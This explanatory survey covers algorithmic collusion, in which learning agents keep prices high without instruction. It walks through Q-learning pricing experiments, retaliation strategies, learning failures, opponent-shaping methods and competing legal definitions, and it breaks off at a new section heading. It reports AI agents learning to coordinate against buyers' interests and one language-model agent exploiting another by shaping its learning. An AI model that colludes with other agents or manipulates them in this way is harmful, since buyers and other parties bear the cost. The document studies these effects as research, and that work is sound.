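# How to tell learned cooperation from failed learning when AI agents stop competing

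## What it means when learning agents stop competing

A learning agent is a program that improves its choices by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Companies use such programs to set prices, and researchers train them to trade, bid in auctions and play games. When several of them share a market or a game, and each is rewarded only for its own results, they often compete, as one would expect. In a fair number of experiments, though, pricing programs keep prices high, and game-playing programs end up drawing or leaving each other alone, without any instruction to do so. The pricing case has drawn the most attention, partly because software already sets so many prices. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that by 2015 algorithms of some kind priced roughly a third of the 1,600 top products on Amazon. Economists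 call the phenomenon algorithmic collusion, but they disagree about whether it is really collusion.

Suppose two sellers each use a learning program to set the price of a product that costs 1 to make. Ordinary competition would bring the price to about 1.47, but both programs have stayed at 1.775 for thousands of rounds. Perhaps each program would respond to a price cut with cuts of its own, so that undercutting loses money. Or the sellers may serve different customers, in which case 1.775 is close to each seller's best price whatever the other charges. Or perhaps undercutting would pay well, but neither program has learned this. In each case, the price record would show the same two flat lines at 1.775. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, use much the same example to argue that a cartel depends on how its members would react to a cheat, which can't be determined from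 prices alone.

### A market small enough to solve

The figures above come from a simulated market that Emilio Calvano and three co-authors used in a widely cited 2020 experiment, and that many others have reused since. Its details appear in full in the critique by den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*. Two firms sell similar products at a unit cost of $c = 1$. In every round both post a price at the same moment, and firm $i$ then sells

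$$q_i = \frac{e^{(a-p_i)/\mu}}{e^{(a-p_1)/\mu} + e^{(a-p_2)/\mu} + 1}$$

Here $p_i$ is the firm's price, $a = 2$ is the quality of the products, and $\mu = 0.25$ measures how different the products seem to customers. As $\mu$ shrinks towards zero, the products become interchangeable. The 1 in the denominator represents customers who buy from neither firm, so $q_i$ can be read as a market share. Profit is $(p_i - c)\,q_i$.

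A firm's *best response* is the strategy that earns it the most, given the other firm's strategy. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which every firm is playing a best response, so no firm can gain by changing its own strategy alone. If the firms meet only once, in equilibrium both charge the Nash price, about 1.473, and each earns 0.223. The Nash price is well above cost because the products differ a little, so each firm keeps some customers even when it is more expensive. Joint profit is highest when both charge the monopoly price, 1.925, and each earns 0.3375, 51 percent more than at the Nash price.

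When both firms charge 1.775, each earns 0.322. This can't be an equilibrium in a single round, because the formula gives a best response of about 1.60, which raises the profit of the firm that cuts its price to 0.353 and lowers its rival's to 0.228. So each firm has a *best-response gain* of about 0.031, or 10 percent, if it considers only the current round.

But the firms meet repeatedly. In such a *repeated game*, a strategy can react to earlier prices, and a firm has to weigh profit now against profit later. A profit one round ahead is worth $\delta$ times as much as the same profit today, where $\delta$ is the *discount factor*, a profit two rounds ahead is worth $\delta^2$ times as much, and so on. The test market uses $\delta = 0.95$, so earning 0.322 in every round forever is worth $0.322/(1-0.95) = 6.44$. By the folk theorem, a classic result, a wide range of outcomes can be Nash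 equilibria of the repeated game if players are patient enough, including prices near the monopoly level. "The Nash price" in this literature nearly always means the equilibrium of a single round. A price above it may or may not be an equilibrium of the repeated game, and much of the argument is about whether it is.

### How the programs learn

Most of the experiments use *Q-learning*. The program keeps a table with one entry, $Q(s,p)$, for every situation $s$ and every price $p$. The entry is an estimate of the total discounted profit from charging $p$ in situation $s$ and then pricing as well as the table allows. In the test market the situation is the pair of prices from the previous round. With fifteen permitted prices there are 225 situations and 3,375 entries per firm. After each round the program revises a single entry, the one for the situation it was in and the price it charged:

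$$Q(s,p) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,p) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{p'} Q(s',p')\right]$$

The profit just earned is $\pi$, and $s'$ is the firm's new situation. The maximum term is the highest entry for $s'$ over all possible next prices $p'$, and it serves as the current guess about what the future is worth. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the new evidence moves the old estimate.

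Suppose $\alpha = 0.15$ and the entry for "both charged 1.775 last round, charge 1.775 again" is 6.00, the highest in its situation. The firm and its rival both charge 1.775, and the firm earns 0.322. The new entry is $0.85 \times 6.00 + 0.15 \times (0.322 + 0.95 \times 6.00)$, or about 6.003. Over many rounds it will rise slowly towards the true value of 6.44. Meanwhile, the entry for cutting to 1.60 in that situation stays the same, because it changes only when the firm makes the cut.

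This is why the programs need *exploration*, meaning that they sometimes try prices that currently look worse to learn what those prices are worth. Usually, a program picks a price at random with probability $\varepsilon_t = e^{-\beta t}$, and otherwise picks the price with the highest entry in its table. Every choice is random at the start, but random choices become rarer as the round number $t$ grows, at a rate set by the constant $\beta$, and eventually stop. Both firms learn throughout, so each program is estimating the value of its prices against a rival that keeps changing.

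In the test market, two agents with separate tables learn side by side. Other experiments use *self-play*, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Either way, an agent experiences only what its training partners do. Tran and Yu point out that a copy never cheats systematically, so nothing in self-play ties an agent's price to its rival's. To find out what an agent has learned, researchers switch off the learning and study the resulting *frozen policy*, which for a Q-learner is a fixed list of one price per situation.

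### How high is high?

Researchers usually report the outcome as a *collusion index*, which places the observed price $p$ on a scale from the Nash price $p^N$ to the monopoly price $p^M$:

$$\text{index} = \frac{p - p^N}{p^M - p^N} = \frac{1.775 - 1.473}{1.925 - 1.473} = \frac{0.302}{0.452} \approx 0.67$$

This result is typical. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learners in the test market and found an average index of 0.668 and an average resting price of 1.775.

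*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) uses a second version of the index, with profits in place of prices. This version gives a noticeably higher number for the same market. At a price of 1.775, the profit index is $(0.322 - 0.223)/(0.3375 - 0.223)$, or 0.86. Profit is nearly flat around its peak, so firms that go two thirds of the way to the monopoly price collect most of the monopoly profit. Numbers from two papers are comparable only if both use the same version.

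Despite the name, neither version indicates a cause. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) shows this with a model of algorithmic pricing that rules out both explicit and implicit collusion but still repeatedly produces collusive-looking prices.

### Four reasons for restraint

In *enforced cooperation*, the agents hold back because a *deviation* would bring a response that takes away more than the deviation gains. A deviation is one agent's departure from the settled pattern, such as one seller undercutting a shared high price. Cutting from 1.775 to 1.60 gains the seller 0.031 for one round. If the rival responds and both sellers then spend just one round at 1.473 before going back up, the cutter loses 0.099 in that round, or 0.094 after discounting, which is about three times the gain. Trigger strategies, the textbook rules of this type, can make the response last much longer. If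 this explanation is right, the rival will react to a cut and the cutter will end up worse off. The same must hold for every deviation open to the cutter, including a patient plan of several steps, because one profitable deviation is enough to undo the arrangement.

Restraint can also be each agent's best play because there is *no real conflict of interest*. If the two sellers were in separate towns, each facing the same demand formula with the rival's term removed, each would earn the most at a price of about 1.80. An observer who wrongly took them for competitors would compute an index of 0.73 and might well suspect a cartel. But a seller that deviates from this price loses profit immediately, whatever the other seller does. A cut to 1.60 lowers its profit from 0.552 to 0.499 in the same round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), which proposes a way to audit pricing programs,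 defines a seller that optimizes on the information it has as not colluding, however high its price.

A subtler possibility is that the agents are following a convention none of them has tested. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, a term from a 1993 paper by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine. Each player responds optimally to what it believes the others would do, but unlike in a Nash equilibrium, those beliefs need to be right only about events that actually occur. Beliefs about everything else can be badly wrong, because nobody strays from the usual pattern and so no experience contradicts them. For a Q-learner, the table entries take the place of beliefs. The entry for staying at 1.775 is accurate because the program uses it constantly, but the entry for cutting to 1.60 may date from early in training, when the rival was still pricing more or less at random.

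Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest, but don't prove, that their pairs ended up in roughly this condition. Their main reason is that in 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs, at least one seller could have earned more against its own partner by playing differently. When a convention is untested, we can only loosely predict how a rival will respond to a deviation. It will do whatever its rarely used entries happen to prescribe, which might be a price war or nothing much. Some deviations could lose money by luck while others pay.

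Finally, *learning may have broken down*. Here an agent has tried the better action but still has a wrong estimate of its value. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) gives a clear example from a different test market, with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and customers who will pay up to 2. The programs had no memory of past prices, which ruled out any direct response to a price cut. Yet prices settled far above cost under one method of exploration, which pushes the programs to try all the prices early on. When the programs explored at random, prices almost always fell to about 1.07, the lowest permitted price above cost. In the high-priced runs, a seller that slightly undercut its rival would have taken the whole market at once, and the rival could not have responded until further learning changed its estimates.

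The last two aren't sharply distinct. Both are *learning failures* if an agent would gain by deviating, since the restraint lasts only because the agents haven't learned this. But an untested convention may happen to be a genuine equilibrium, in which case no agent has lost anything by failing to test it.

| Reason for restraint | What the rival does after a cut | Does cutting pay? |
|---|---|---|
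| Enforced cooperation | Responds by more than its short-run interest calls for | No, whichever deviation the cutter picks |
| No conflict of interest | Has no reason to react | No, it loses in the first round |
| Untested convention | Follows entries it has hardly ever used | Varies by pair and by deviation |
| Breakdown of learning | Little, or an ordinary short-run adjustment | Yes, from the first round |

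The middle column is hard to interpret because ordinary competitors also lower their prices when a rival does. Tran and Yu calculate that, in the test market, a firm maximizing only its current profit would answer a rival's ten-cent cut with a cut of about three to four and a half cents. A researcher who counts any price drop as punishment will therefore mistake this ordinary adjustment for retaliation. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) attributes between a third and a half of the rival's raw response to this adjustment when the rival could see the cut. The experiment also included a condition that hid the rival's prices from the part of the program that sets the price, which made retaliation against a cut impossible. In that condition, keeping the same partner still raised prices about as much as it did overall.

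### Cooperation and collusion

None of this settles whether the restraint is bad. Two fishing crews that both limit their catch, each ready to fish harder if the other does, may be following the same rule as two sellers that both hold a high price. People call the first arrangement cooperation and the second collusion, mostly because of who is harmed. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (2026) defines collusion among AI agents as cooperation "in an undesired manner". It follows an earlier classification by Hammond and colleagues, which lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict as core ways that multi-agent systems can fail.

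"Undesired" has to mean undesired by someone outside the group, since the agents inside it are doing well. In the test market, the outsiders are the buyers. When the price rises from 1.473 to 1.775, the share of customers who buy falls from 94 to 83 percent, and those who still buy pay 20 percent more. By the standard welfare formula for this demand model, buyers lose about 0.27 per round while the two sellers together gain about 0.20. Cooperation among the fishing crews could easily benefit outsiders, because a healthy fish stock is good for nearly everyone. So it seems that nobody can remove an agent's capacity for enforced collusion without affecting its capacity for enforced cooperation, at least if both rest on the same learned rule.

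### What should count as collusion

Calvano and colleagues write that economists generally agree that collusion means more than high prices. They rely on a definition from the economist Joseph Harrington, who wrote in 2018 that firms collude when their strategies reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing. This is enforced cooperation applied to prices. The definition is useful because it ties collusion to a mechanism that repeated-game theory explains, and excludes sellers who have merely priced badly.

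Calvano and colleagues distinguished *genuine* collusion, in which the programs keep prices up because a cut would bring retaliation, from *spurious* collusion, in which they are missing an opportunity to earn more. They looked for cases that only one of the two could explain. If a program gives future profit almost no weight (a low $\delta$), the threat of later punishment can't deter it from cutting its price, so a high price must reflect spurious collusion. When the programs explored randomly, prices were competitive at low $\delta$ and rose as $\delta$ grew, as expected if the collusion is genuine.

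Other researchers classify these cases differently. Conjeaud and colleagues distinguish at least three related phenomena called algorithmic collusion: sellers who estimate demand as if they had no competitors, programs that learn to reward and punish, and programs without memory whose behavior becomes synchronized. *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) uses "naive" for high prices that result from firms' independent pricing experiments. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learners can lock in high prices, and classifies this outcome as spurious collusion.

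In 2023 the mathematician Arnoud den Boer proposed a mathematical definition of algorithmic collusion. Bichler and colleagues describe it as similar to their own, under which algorithmic collusion occurs when learning algorithms reach an outcome above the one-round equilibrium without being programmed to. In joint work with Meylahn and Schinkel, however, den Boer requires much more before treating such an outcome as a threat to competition. They hold that one should judge a pricing algorithm by what it does for the firm over the whole time the firm uses it, not by the price rules left in the table at the end of training.

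Q-learners in the test market take between 400,000 and several million rounds to settle, but with a discount factor of $\delta = 0.95$, a profit 100 rounds away is worth only 0.6 percent of the same profit today. The 2026 *Management Science* version of *Artificial Collusion* therefore concludes that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria too slowly to matter to the firm's objective. Calvano's group anticipated part of this objection in 2020 and suggested that firms could train their programs offline or use them in markets with very short rounds. Offline training helps only if what a program learns still works against a real competitor.

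Chen Tang tries to describe these positions with one set of terms in the 2024 survey *Algorithmic Collusion in Dynamic Pricing*. According to Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, Tang keeps the labels "spurious" and "genuine" and adds "authentic" for collusion that meets den Boer's definition.

Other researchers treat a high price as enough to call an outcome collusion. Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, adopt a definition from Ibrahim Abada and co-authors, who argue that consumers are harmed by the price itself, not by the rule or learning process behind it. A buyer who pays 1.775 is no better off if the sellers reached that price by accident. This definition also has the advantage that prices are often public, while the inner workings of a pricing program seldom are. Some regulators can act on roughly this basis. Britain's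 Competition and Markets Authority may be able to remedy coordination through a market investigation without establishing that the firms reached any common understanding, according to its *AI and collusion frontiers opportunities and challenges* (2026).

The outcome-based use is too broad. Depending on how an analyst sets the competitive benchmark, it can include the two sellers in separate towns, and it treats a program that would start undercutting after more exploration the same as one that would fight a price war. Tests based on *regret*, which is how much more a seller would have earned by charging different prices against the same history of rivals' prices, are meant to distinguish some of these cases without inspecting the programs.

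Harrington's definition may have the opposite problem of covering too little. A post on the linguistics blog Language Log, *More on algorithmic culture*, reproduces the abstract of a theory paper about two sellers who choose their pricing algorithms and then leave them to run. The paper proves that prices near the monopoly level can arise in a Nash equilibrium of that choice even when neither algorithm encodes a threat. "Spurious" doesn't describe this outcome, since neither seller has failed to optimize, and nor does "genuine", since neither punishes the other. The abstract suggests widening the definition of algorithmic collusion, which is reasonable, but one could equally conclude that high prices can have causes other than enforcement and learning failure.

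These definitions can lead to very different conclusions about the same results, as they do for the 1,024 pairs of Q-learners. With an average index of 0.668, the pairs collude by the outcome-based definition. Calvano and colleagues call the prices learned by patient, randomly exploring programs genuine collusion, because such programs punish a defection from the high price. Den Boer and colleagues reject that label and argue that strategies with no reward-punishment scheme can generate the same price pattern. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso judge the collusion in their own pairs genuine with respect to a one-round price cut, which usually loses money, but spurious with respect to the best deviation a seller could have found.

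## How the threat of retaliation keeps agents from competing

Suppose two firms sell the same product and share a monopoly profit of 100 per round, 50 each. A firm that shaves a cent off its price takes nearly all the customers and earns almost 100. It can do this only once, because its rival then drops its price to cost and keeps it there, and from the next round on both firms earn 0. With a discount factor of $\delta$, holding the high price forever is worth

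$$50 + 50\delta + 50\delta^2 + \dots = \frac{50}{1-\delta}$$

and undercutting is worth 100. So restraint is a best response when $50/(1-\delta) \ge 100$, which means $\delta \ge 0.5$. No threat can restrain a less patient firm in this market, because a firm can always refuse to sell, and so no rival can push its profit below 0. With $n$ firms each share shrinks to $100/n$ and the threshold rises to $1 - 1/n$, or two thirds for three firms and three quarters for four.

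The same reasoning works for any market. If a firm earns $\pi^C$ per round by holding the high price, $\pi^D$ in the round when it makes its best cut, and $\pi^N$ per round once competition has returned, it should hold the price when

$$\delta \ge \frac{\pi^D - \pi^C}{\pi^D - \pi^N}$$

In the test market, a firm earns 0.3375 per period when all firms charge the monopoly price, 0.412 when it undercuts the others, and 0.223 under competition. The threat of permanent competition therefore deters undercutting if the discount factor is at least about 0.39. At a price of 1.775, where Q-learners typically end up, the threshold is only about 0.24. The firms' discount factor is 0.95, far above both thresholds, so a much milder threat would restrain them.

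### Threats worth carrying out

The rival in the example follows a *grim trigger* rule, which means it holds the high price until somebody deviates and then competes forever. This is the standard threat in textbook models of cartels. It is easy to believe because once both firms charge cost, neither can earn more by changing its own price, so a firm loses nothing by carrying out the threat.

Other threats are harder to believe. A firm might threaten to give its product away for a hundred rounds after any price cut by its rival. A rival that believed this would never cut, so the pair would be in a Nash equilibrium. But once a cut had happened, carrying out the threat would hurt the firm that made it, and a rival that realized this could cut safely. Game theorists therefore often use a stricter test, *subgame perfect equilibrium*, in which every player's strategy must be a best response after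 every possible history, including histories that would never occur if the players followed their strategies.

*Tit-for-tat*, probably the best-known rule for repeated games, usually fails the stricter test. It comes from the *prisoner's dilemma*, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In a common version, both earn 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and leaves the other player with 0. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. If two players follow it and one defects by accident, they take turns defecting from then on. A patient player who has just been cheated would do better to let the defection pass. At $\delta = 0.95$, retaliating earns that player 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, worth about 51 in total, while forgiving earns 3 in every round, worth 60.

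In the 1980s, the economist Dilip Abreu worked out how to make harsh punishments credible. In his *penal codes*, a deviation starts a fixed sequence of play, and if a player doesn't carry out its part, a punishment starts from the beginning. The simplest kind, the stick and carrot, is one bad round followed by a return to cooperation. In the first market with $\delta = 0.6$, both firms might respond to a deviation by selling below cost for one round, losing 40 each, and then going back to earning 50 each per round. A price cut then gains 50 now but costs 90 in the next round, which is worth 54 today, so a firm does better not to cut. A firm also does better to take part in the price war than to sit it out. Taking part is worth $-40 + 0.6 \times 50/0.4 = 35$, while a firm that refuses saves the 40 but faces the same war a round later, which is worth only $0.6 \times 35 = 21$.

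A simple learner often remembers just one round, which limits the rules it can follow. In the prisoner's dilemma, such a rule is a list of moves, one for each way the last round could have gone:

| Last round | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Only the other player defected | Defect | Defect | Defect |
| Only this player defected | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |
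| Both defected | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |

*Win-stay, lose-shift* repeats a move that earned 3 or 5 and switches after a 0 or a 1. When both players follow it, a single defection leads to one round of mutual defection and then a return to cooperation, much like a brief stick-and-carrot punishment. With the payoffs above, one round of punishment is slightly too short to deter defection, because the defector gains 2 immediately and loses 2 a round later, when the loss counts for slightly less. It would be long enough if mutual cooperation earned somewhat more.

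### What a learner has to pick up

A Q-learner starts without any of these rules. To learn one by trial and error, it needs a memory that includes its rival's last price, because otherwise it can't react to a price cut. It also needs to give future profits enough weight for a later loss to outweigh an immediate gain. Finally, it needs experience of being punished, which is the hardest of the three requirements to meet.

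At the start of training both firms price at random, so a firm's price cut doesn't affect what its rival does next. The best reply is the price that earns the most in the current round. A firm can learn that cutting is costly only after its rival has started to react to cuts, and the rival can learn to react only if cuts still happen occasionally. Exploration therefore has to fade slowly.

### The 2020 pricing experiment

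Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether pricing programs could meet these conditions without help. Earlier researchers had found high prices in simulations but had mostly examined the prices rather than the strategies behind them. In a 2008 simulation by Waltman and Kaymak, Q-learners held back output even when they had no memory and no concern for the future, which suggests that they had failed to learn.

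Two Q-learners with one round of memory competed in the test market. The 15 permitted prices were evenly spaced from about 1.43, just below the Nash price, to about 1.97, just above the monopoly price. The programs' tables began with the profits a firm could expect against a rival that priced at random. The experiment ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. A session ended when neither firm's best price had changed in any of the 225 situations for 100,000 rounds in a row.

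The profit index averaged between 0.70 and 0.90, depending on the learning rate and how fast exploration faded. Most of the detailed results come from one combination, with a learning rate of $\alpha = 0.15$ and exploration fading at $\beta = 4 \times 10^{-6}$. At that speed, half of a firm's choices are still random after about 173,000 rounds, and about 2 percent after a million. Random exploration alone updates each table entry about 20 times on average. With these settings, the profit index averaged 0.85. Both prices stopped changing in 64 percent of sessions, though the two firms charged the same price in fewer than half of these. In another 24 percent, the firms alternated between two pairs of prices, and the remaining 12 percent ended in longer cycles.

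Calvano and colleagues checked whether the firms were playing best responses. Once a rival's policy is frozen, the rival is a fixed part of the environment, and one can solve for the most profitable reply. In 50.5 percent of sessions, both firms' policies were best responses in the situations that arose, so the pair was in a Nash equilibrium. The average firm gave up only 0.2 percent of its discounted profit by not playing its best response. By contrast, the pairs studied by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso almost never reached equilibrium. Equilibrium was far more common in sessions with constant prices (67 percent) than in those with cycles of three rounds or more (2.5 percent). Almost no pair passed the stricter test of subgame perfection, which requires best responses in all 225 possible situations. This isn't surprising, since a firm hardly ever encounters most of them.

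To see how a firm would react to a deviation, the researchers froze both policies and forced one firm to cut its price for a single round, to the level that would earn it the most in that round. Both firms then followed their tables again. On average, the rival cut its own price in the next round, and both prices then climbed gradually, in most cases returning to the old level within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lost money in more than 95 percent of cases. When both firms had been charging 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54, and the firm that had cut lost 3 to 4 percent of its discounted profit on average.

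Calvano and colleagues read this as learned punishment, and the small cuts are the best evidence. Starting from 1.78, the rival dropped to about 1.54 however small the cut was. After a single-step cut to 1.74, the demand formula puts the rival's most profitable one-round reply at about 1.59, so the rival gave up immediate profit by going lower. The firm that made the cut also lowered its price further, so both prices fell below the original cut. A system merely drifting back to its resting point would be unlikely to overshoot like this. Large cuts are less informative because the most profitable one-round reply to a price of 1.60 is about 1.53, so a drop to 1.54 looks much like ordinary competition.

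If retaliation holds prices up, prices should fall when retaliation can't work, and they mostly did. As the researchers lowered the discount factor, the profit index fell from over 0.80 to 0.16 at $\delta = 0.35$. Up to 0.12 of that 0.16 could come from the spacing of the permitted prices. Programs without memory also made only modest gains. Contrary to this pattern, profits rose slightly when the discount factor fell below 0.35. The researchers suspected a side effect of the learning formula, in which a lower $\delta$ also gives new information more weight. Across the settings for learning and exploration, harsher punishment was correlated with higher profits (0.76).

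No pair learned a grim trigger. While the programs explore, one of them will eventually cut a price by accident, and a grim trigger would then lock both firms into a price war. The policies they learned were forgiving. In 92 percent of sessions, the firms would return to their usual prices from any of the 225 possible situations. This resembles Abreu's stick-and-carrot strategy, but the punishment was milder, since prices stayed well above the Nash level, and the return was slower.

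These patterns held up in many variations of the market, though not equally well. The profit index fell to 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four, and the punishments became longer and generally harsher. The index was still 0.76 when one firm's unit cost was half the other's. High profits held up least well when a firm entered and left the market at random. In that market, the index fell below 0.60, fewer than 10 percent of sessions ended in equilibrium, and price cuts were profitable in a sizable share of cases. So some of the remaining profit there was not protected by an effective threat of retaliation.

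The experiment didn't test what happens when each firm's costs change independently and stay changed for a while. This could matter a lot, because a firm that sees its rival cut prices would have to work out whether the rival is cheating or has found a cheaper supplier. Punishing every cut would start needless price wars, while excusing every cut would invite cheating. Other researchers have since disputed the interpretation that the agents punish each other, even in the basic market.

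### Taking turns, and learning faster

Real sellers rarely change their prices at the same instant. In *Autonomous algorithmic collusion*, Klein (2021) had two Q-learners take turns setting prices, so each price lasted two rounds. The firm whose turn it was saw its rival's current price and could react to a cut without remembering anything else. The products were identical and cost nothing to make, and the firms chose among seven prices from 0 to 1, with the monopoly price at 0.5.

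In 667 of 1,000 runs, the two firms ended in a Nash equilibrium with profits above the competitive benchmark. In 241 of these, both charged the monopoly price of 0.5. Klein then forced one firm in each of those 241 runs to cut its price. The cut set off a downward price spiral that left that firm worse off, and after a few rounds the price jumped back to 0.5.

With 25 permitted prices instead of seven, average profits stayed above the competitive benchmark, but almost no run ended in equilibrium. The firms undercut each other in small steps until one jumped back to a high price, and then the undercutting began again. In each run the same firm always made the costly jump, while the other earned more and played a best response. The learning method that produced enforced cooperation with seven prices therefore produced something closer to a learning failure with 25. In *Convergence to multiple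 price equilibria in algorithmic collusion*, Siegieda (2026) studied turn-taking sellers with different amounts of memory and warns that average prices and profits conceal this kind of variety.

Q-learners are also slow. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) tested a newer method, soft actor-critic, in the same market. One neural network estimates what prices are worth, and another chooses them. Each observation also changes the estimates for similar prices, which speeds up learning. The programs trained for only 50,000 rounds, though that is still nearly six years if a round lasts an hour. After training, 36 percent of forced price cuts lost money. In those cases, the rival punished the cut for one round, and then the two firms gradually raised prices again, matching each other at each step.

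This is weaker evidence of enforcement than the 2020 result. The profit index averaged about 0.30, while firms that picked prices at random would have reached about 0.40. The share of price cuts that lost money was higher after 10,000 rounds, at 41 percent, when prices were still close to the Nash level. At the Nash price a cut loses money even if nobody retaliates, so an unprofitable cut is a sign of enforcement only where prices are high. The averaged price paths that show retaliation also include only the runs in which the cut had lost money. Still, the programs missed little profit by not cutting prices. The median cut gained about 0.003 percent, so most programs were close to indifferent between cutting their price and keeping it.

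### Cooperation that survives constant exploration

In all of these experiments, exploration fades or the researchers switch it off before testing. A firm whose market keeps changing would probably want its program to keep exploring, but two programs that keep exploring never settle permanently. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, therefore measured how much of the time programs cooperate. Their Q-learners, which remembered one round, played the prisoner's dilemma for 200 million rounds. In the main simulations, the exploration rate was fixed at a value between 10 and 20 percent.

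In this setting, two players using the same rule can be in equilibrium only if both always defect, both use the grim trigger, or both use win-stay, lose-shift. The grim trigger almost never appeared, for much the same reason as in the pricing experiment. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from accidents, and for some payoffs the players spent most of their time using cooperative rules of this kind.

Whether they did depended largely on how easily chance could dislodge each equilibrium. A player leaves an equilibrium when a run of unusual rounds reverses the order of two entries in its table, which is most likely where the entries are closest together. Meylahn and Schäfer compared the smallest such gap under win-stay, lose-shift with the smallest gap under constant defection. The first is larger when the discount factor exceeds

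$$\delta^c = \frac{2(T + P - R - S)}{(1-\varepsilon)\left[2(R-P) + \varepsilon(P + S - R - T)\right]}$$

where $R$ is the payoff from mutual cooperation, $P$ from mutual defection, $T$ from defecting alone and $S$ from cooperating alone, and $\varepsilon$ is the exploration rate. Take $T = 1$, $R = 0.8$, $P = 0.1$ and $S = 0$. If exploration is negligible, win-stay, lose-shift is an equilibrium once $\delta$ reaches about 0.29, but it becomes the more stable of the two only at 0.43. At an exploration rate of 10 percent, that second threshold rises to 0.54. So a threat can be strong enough to deter a deliberate deviation and still too weak to survive the learners' own noise.

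Across 13,680 combinations of settings, the formula predicted well where constant defection stops dominating. It predicted less reliably where full mutual cooperation takes over, partly because there were also periods when only one player defected. Meylahn and Schäfer don't call the result algorithmic collusion yet, because someone would still have to show that firms would want to use such programs.

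### Learners that take each other's learning into account

Q-learners treat their rivals as part of the environment, even though the rivals are learning too. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) tried a different approach, called LOLA, in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Their agents played the repeated prisoner's dilemma with policies that gave a probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the two policies and $V_1$ and $V_2$ the players' expected returns. A naive learner changes $\theta_1$ in the direction that raises $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$ fastest, as if $\theta_2$ were fixed. Pairs of naive learners nearly always ended up defecting.

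A LOLA learner looks one step ahead. It assumes that the other player is about to make a naive update of its own, $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2(\theta_1, \theta_2)$, where $\eta$ is the size of the step, and it tries to raise $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$. This adds a term to the naive update:

$$\eta\,\left(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1\right)^{\top} \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$$

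The first factor measures how much player 1 gains if player 2's policy changes. The second measures how a change in player 1's policy alters the direction in which player 2 learns. If player 1 always defects, player 2 never gains by cooperating, so it learns to defect as well. But if player 1 cooperates only after player 2 has cooperated, player 2's next update moves it toward cooperation. The naive update leaves out the resulting benefit to player 1.

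Pairs of LOLA learners arrived at something close to tit-for-tat. After a round in which only one player defected, the cheated player usually defected next and the other cooperated. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), this surprised the researchers, who had not built the strategy in. In the pricing experiments, retaliation makes a price cut unprofitable for a rival that has stopped learning. Between LOLA learners, it also influences what the other player learns.

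The first version of LOLA had limits. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes the tit-for-tat result as one for agents with tabular policies, which hold a separate probability for each situation, though Foerster's group also got cooperation from neural networks in a small grid world. The basic method needs the other player's policy, or an estimate of it from past behavior. Its central assumption, that the other player is a naive learner, is false whenever two LOLA learners meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behavior "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without being shaped itself.

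Later methods need less information about the opponent, but they don't always lead to reciprocity. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), one language-model agent learned to exploit another in the repeated prisoner's dilemma by influencing how it learned. The first agent averaged 3.96 points per round, more than tit-for-tat could have earned, while its opponent averaged 0.1, less than it would have got from mutual defection.

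Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, went further and used a neural network to discover the learning rule itself. After every match, the network takes only the agent's own experience and payoffs as input and computes how to change the agent's policy. It was trained over lifetimes of 100 matches, at first 40 percent against copies of itself, 40 percent against naive learners, and the rest against opponents that almost always cooperated or almost always defected. Later training added opponents that had learned to exploit the rule. In tournaments across five games, including the prisoner's dilemma, the rule had the best average score both overall and when playing itself.

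The self-play score is weak evidence that the rule learned to reciprocate out of self-interest. When the rule trained against a copy of itself, Lee and colleagues credited both agents with the average of their two returns. An agent credited with half of its partner's gains has a reason to cooperate even if the partner would never retaliate. Against naive learners, they credited the rule only with its own return, so its behavior there is better evidence of what it learned out of self-interest.

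## How failed learning produces the same high prices

Pricing programs can enforce cooperation only if they remember past prices and give some weight to future profit. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, simulated two sellers whose programs did neither. Their products were identical and cost 2 each to make. Customers would pay up to 10, bought from the cheaper seller, and split evenly if the prices were equal. With 100 permitted prices, the Nash price was either 2.03 or 2.13. Prices settled far above that in all 100 runs, with a median of 8.34 and a minimum of 5.06.

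At 8.34, a seller could have nearly doubled its profit by cutting its price one step. The programs gave no weight to later profit, so no threat could have deterred them from cutting. They kept the price high only because they hadn't learned that a cut would raise their profit.

### Estimates that start too high

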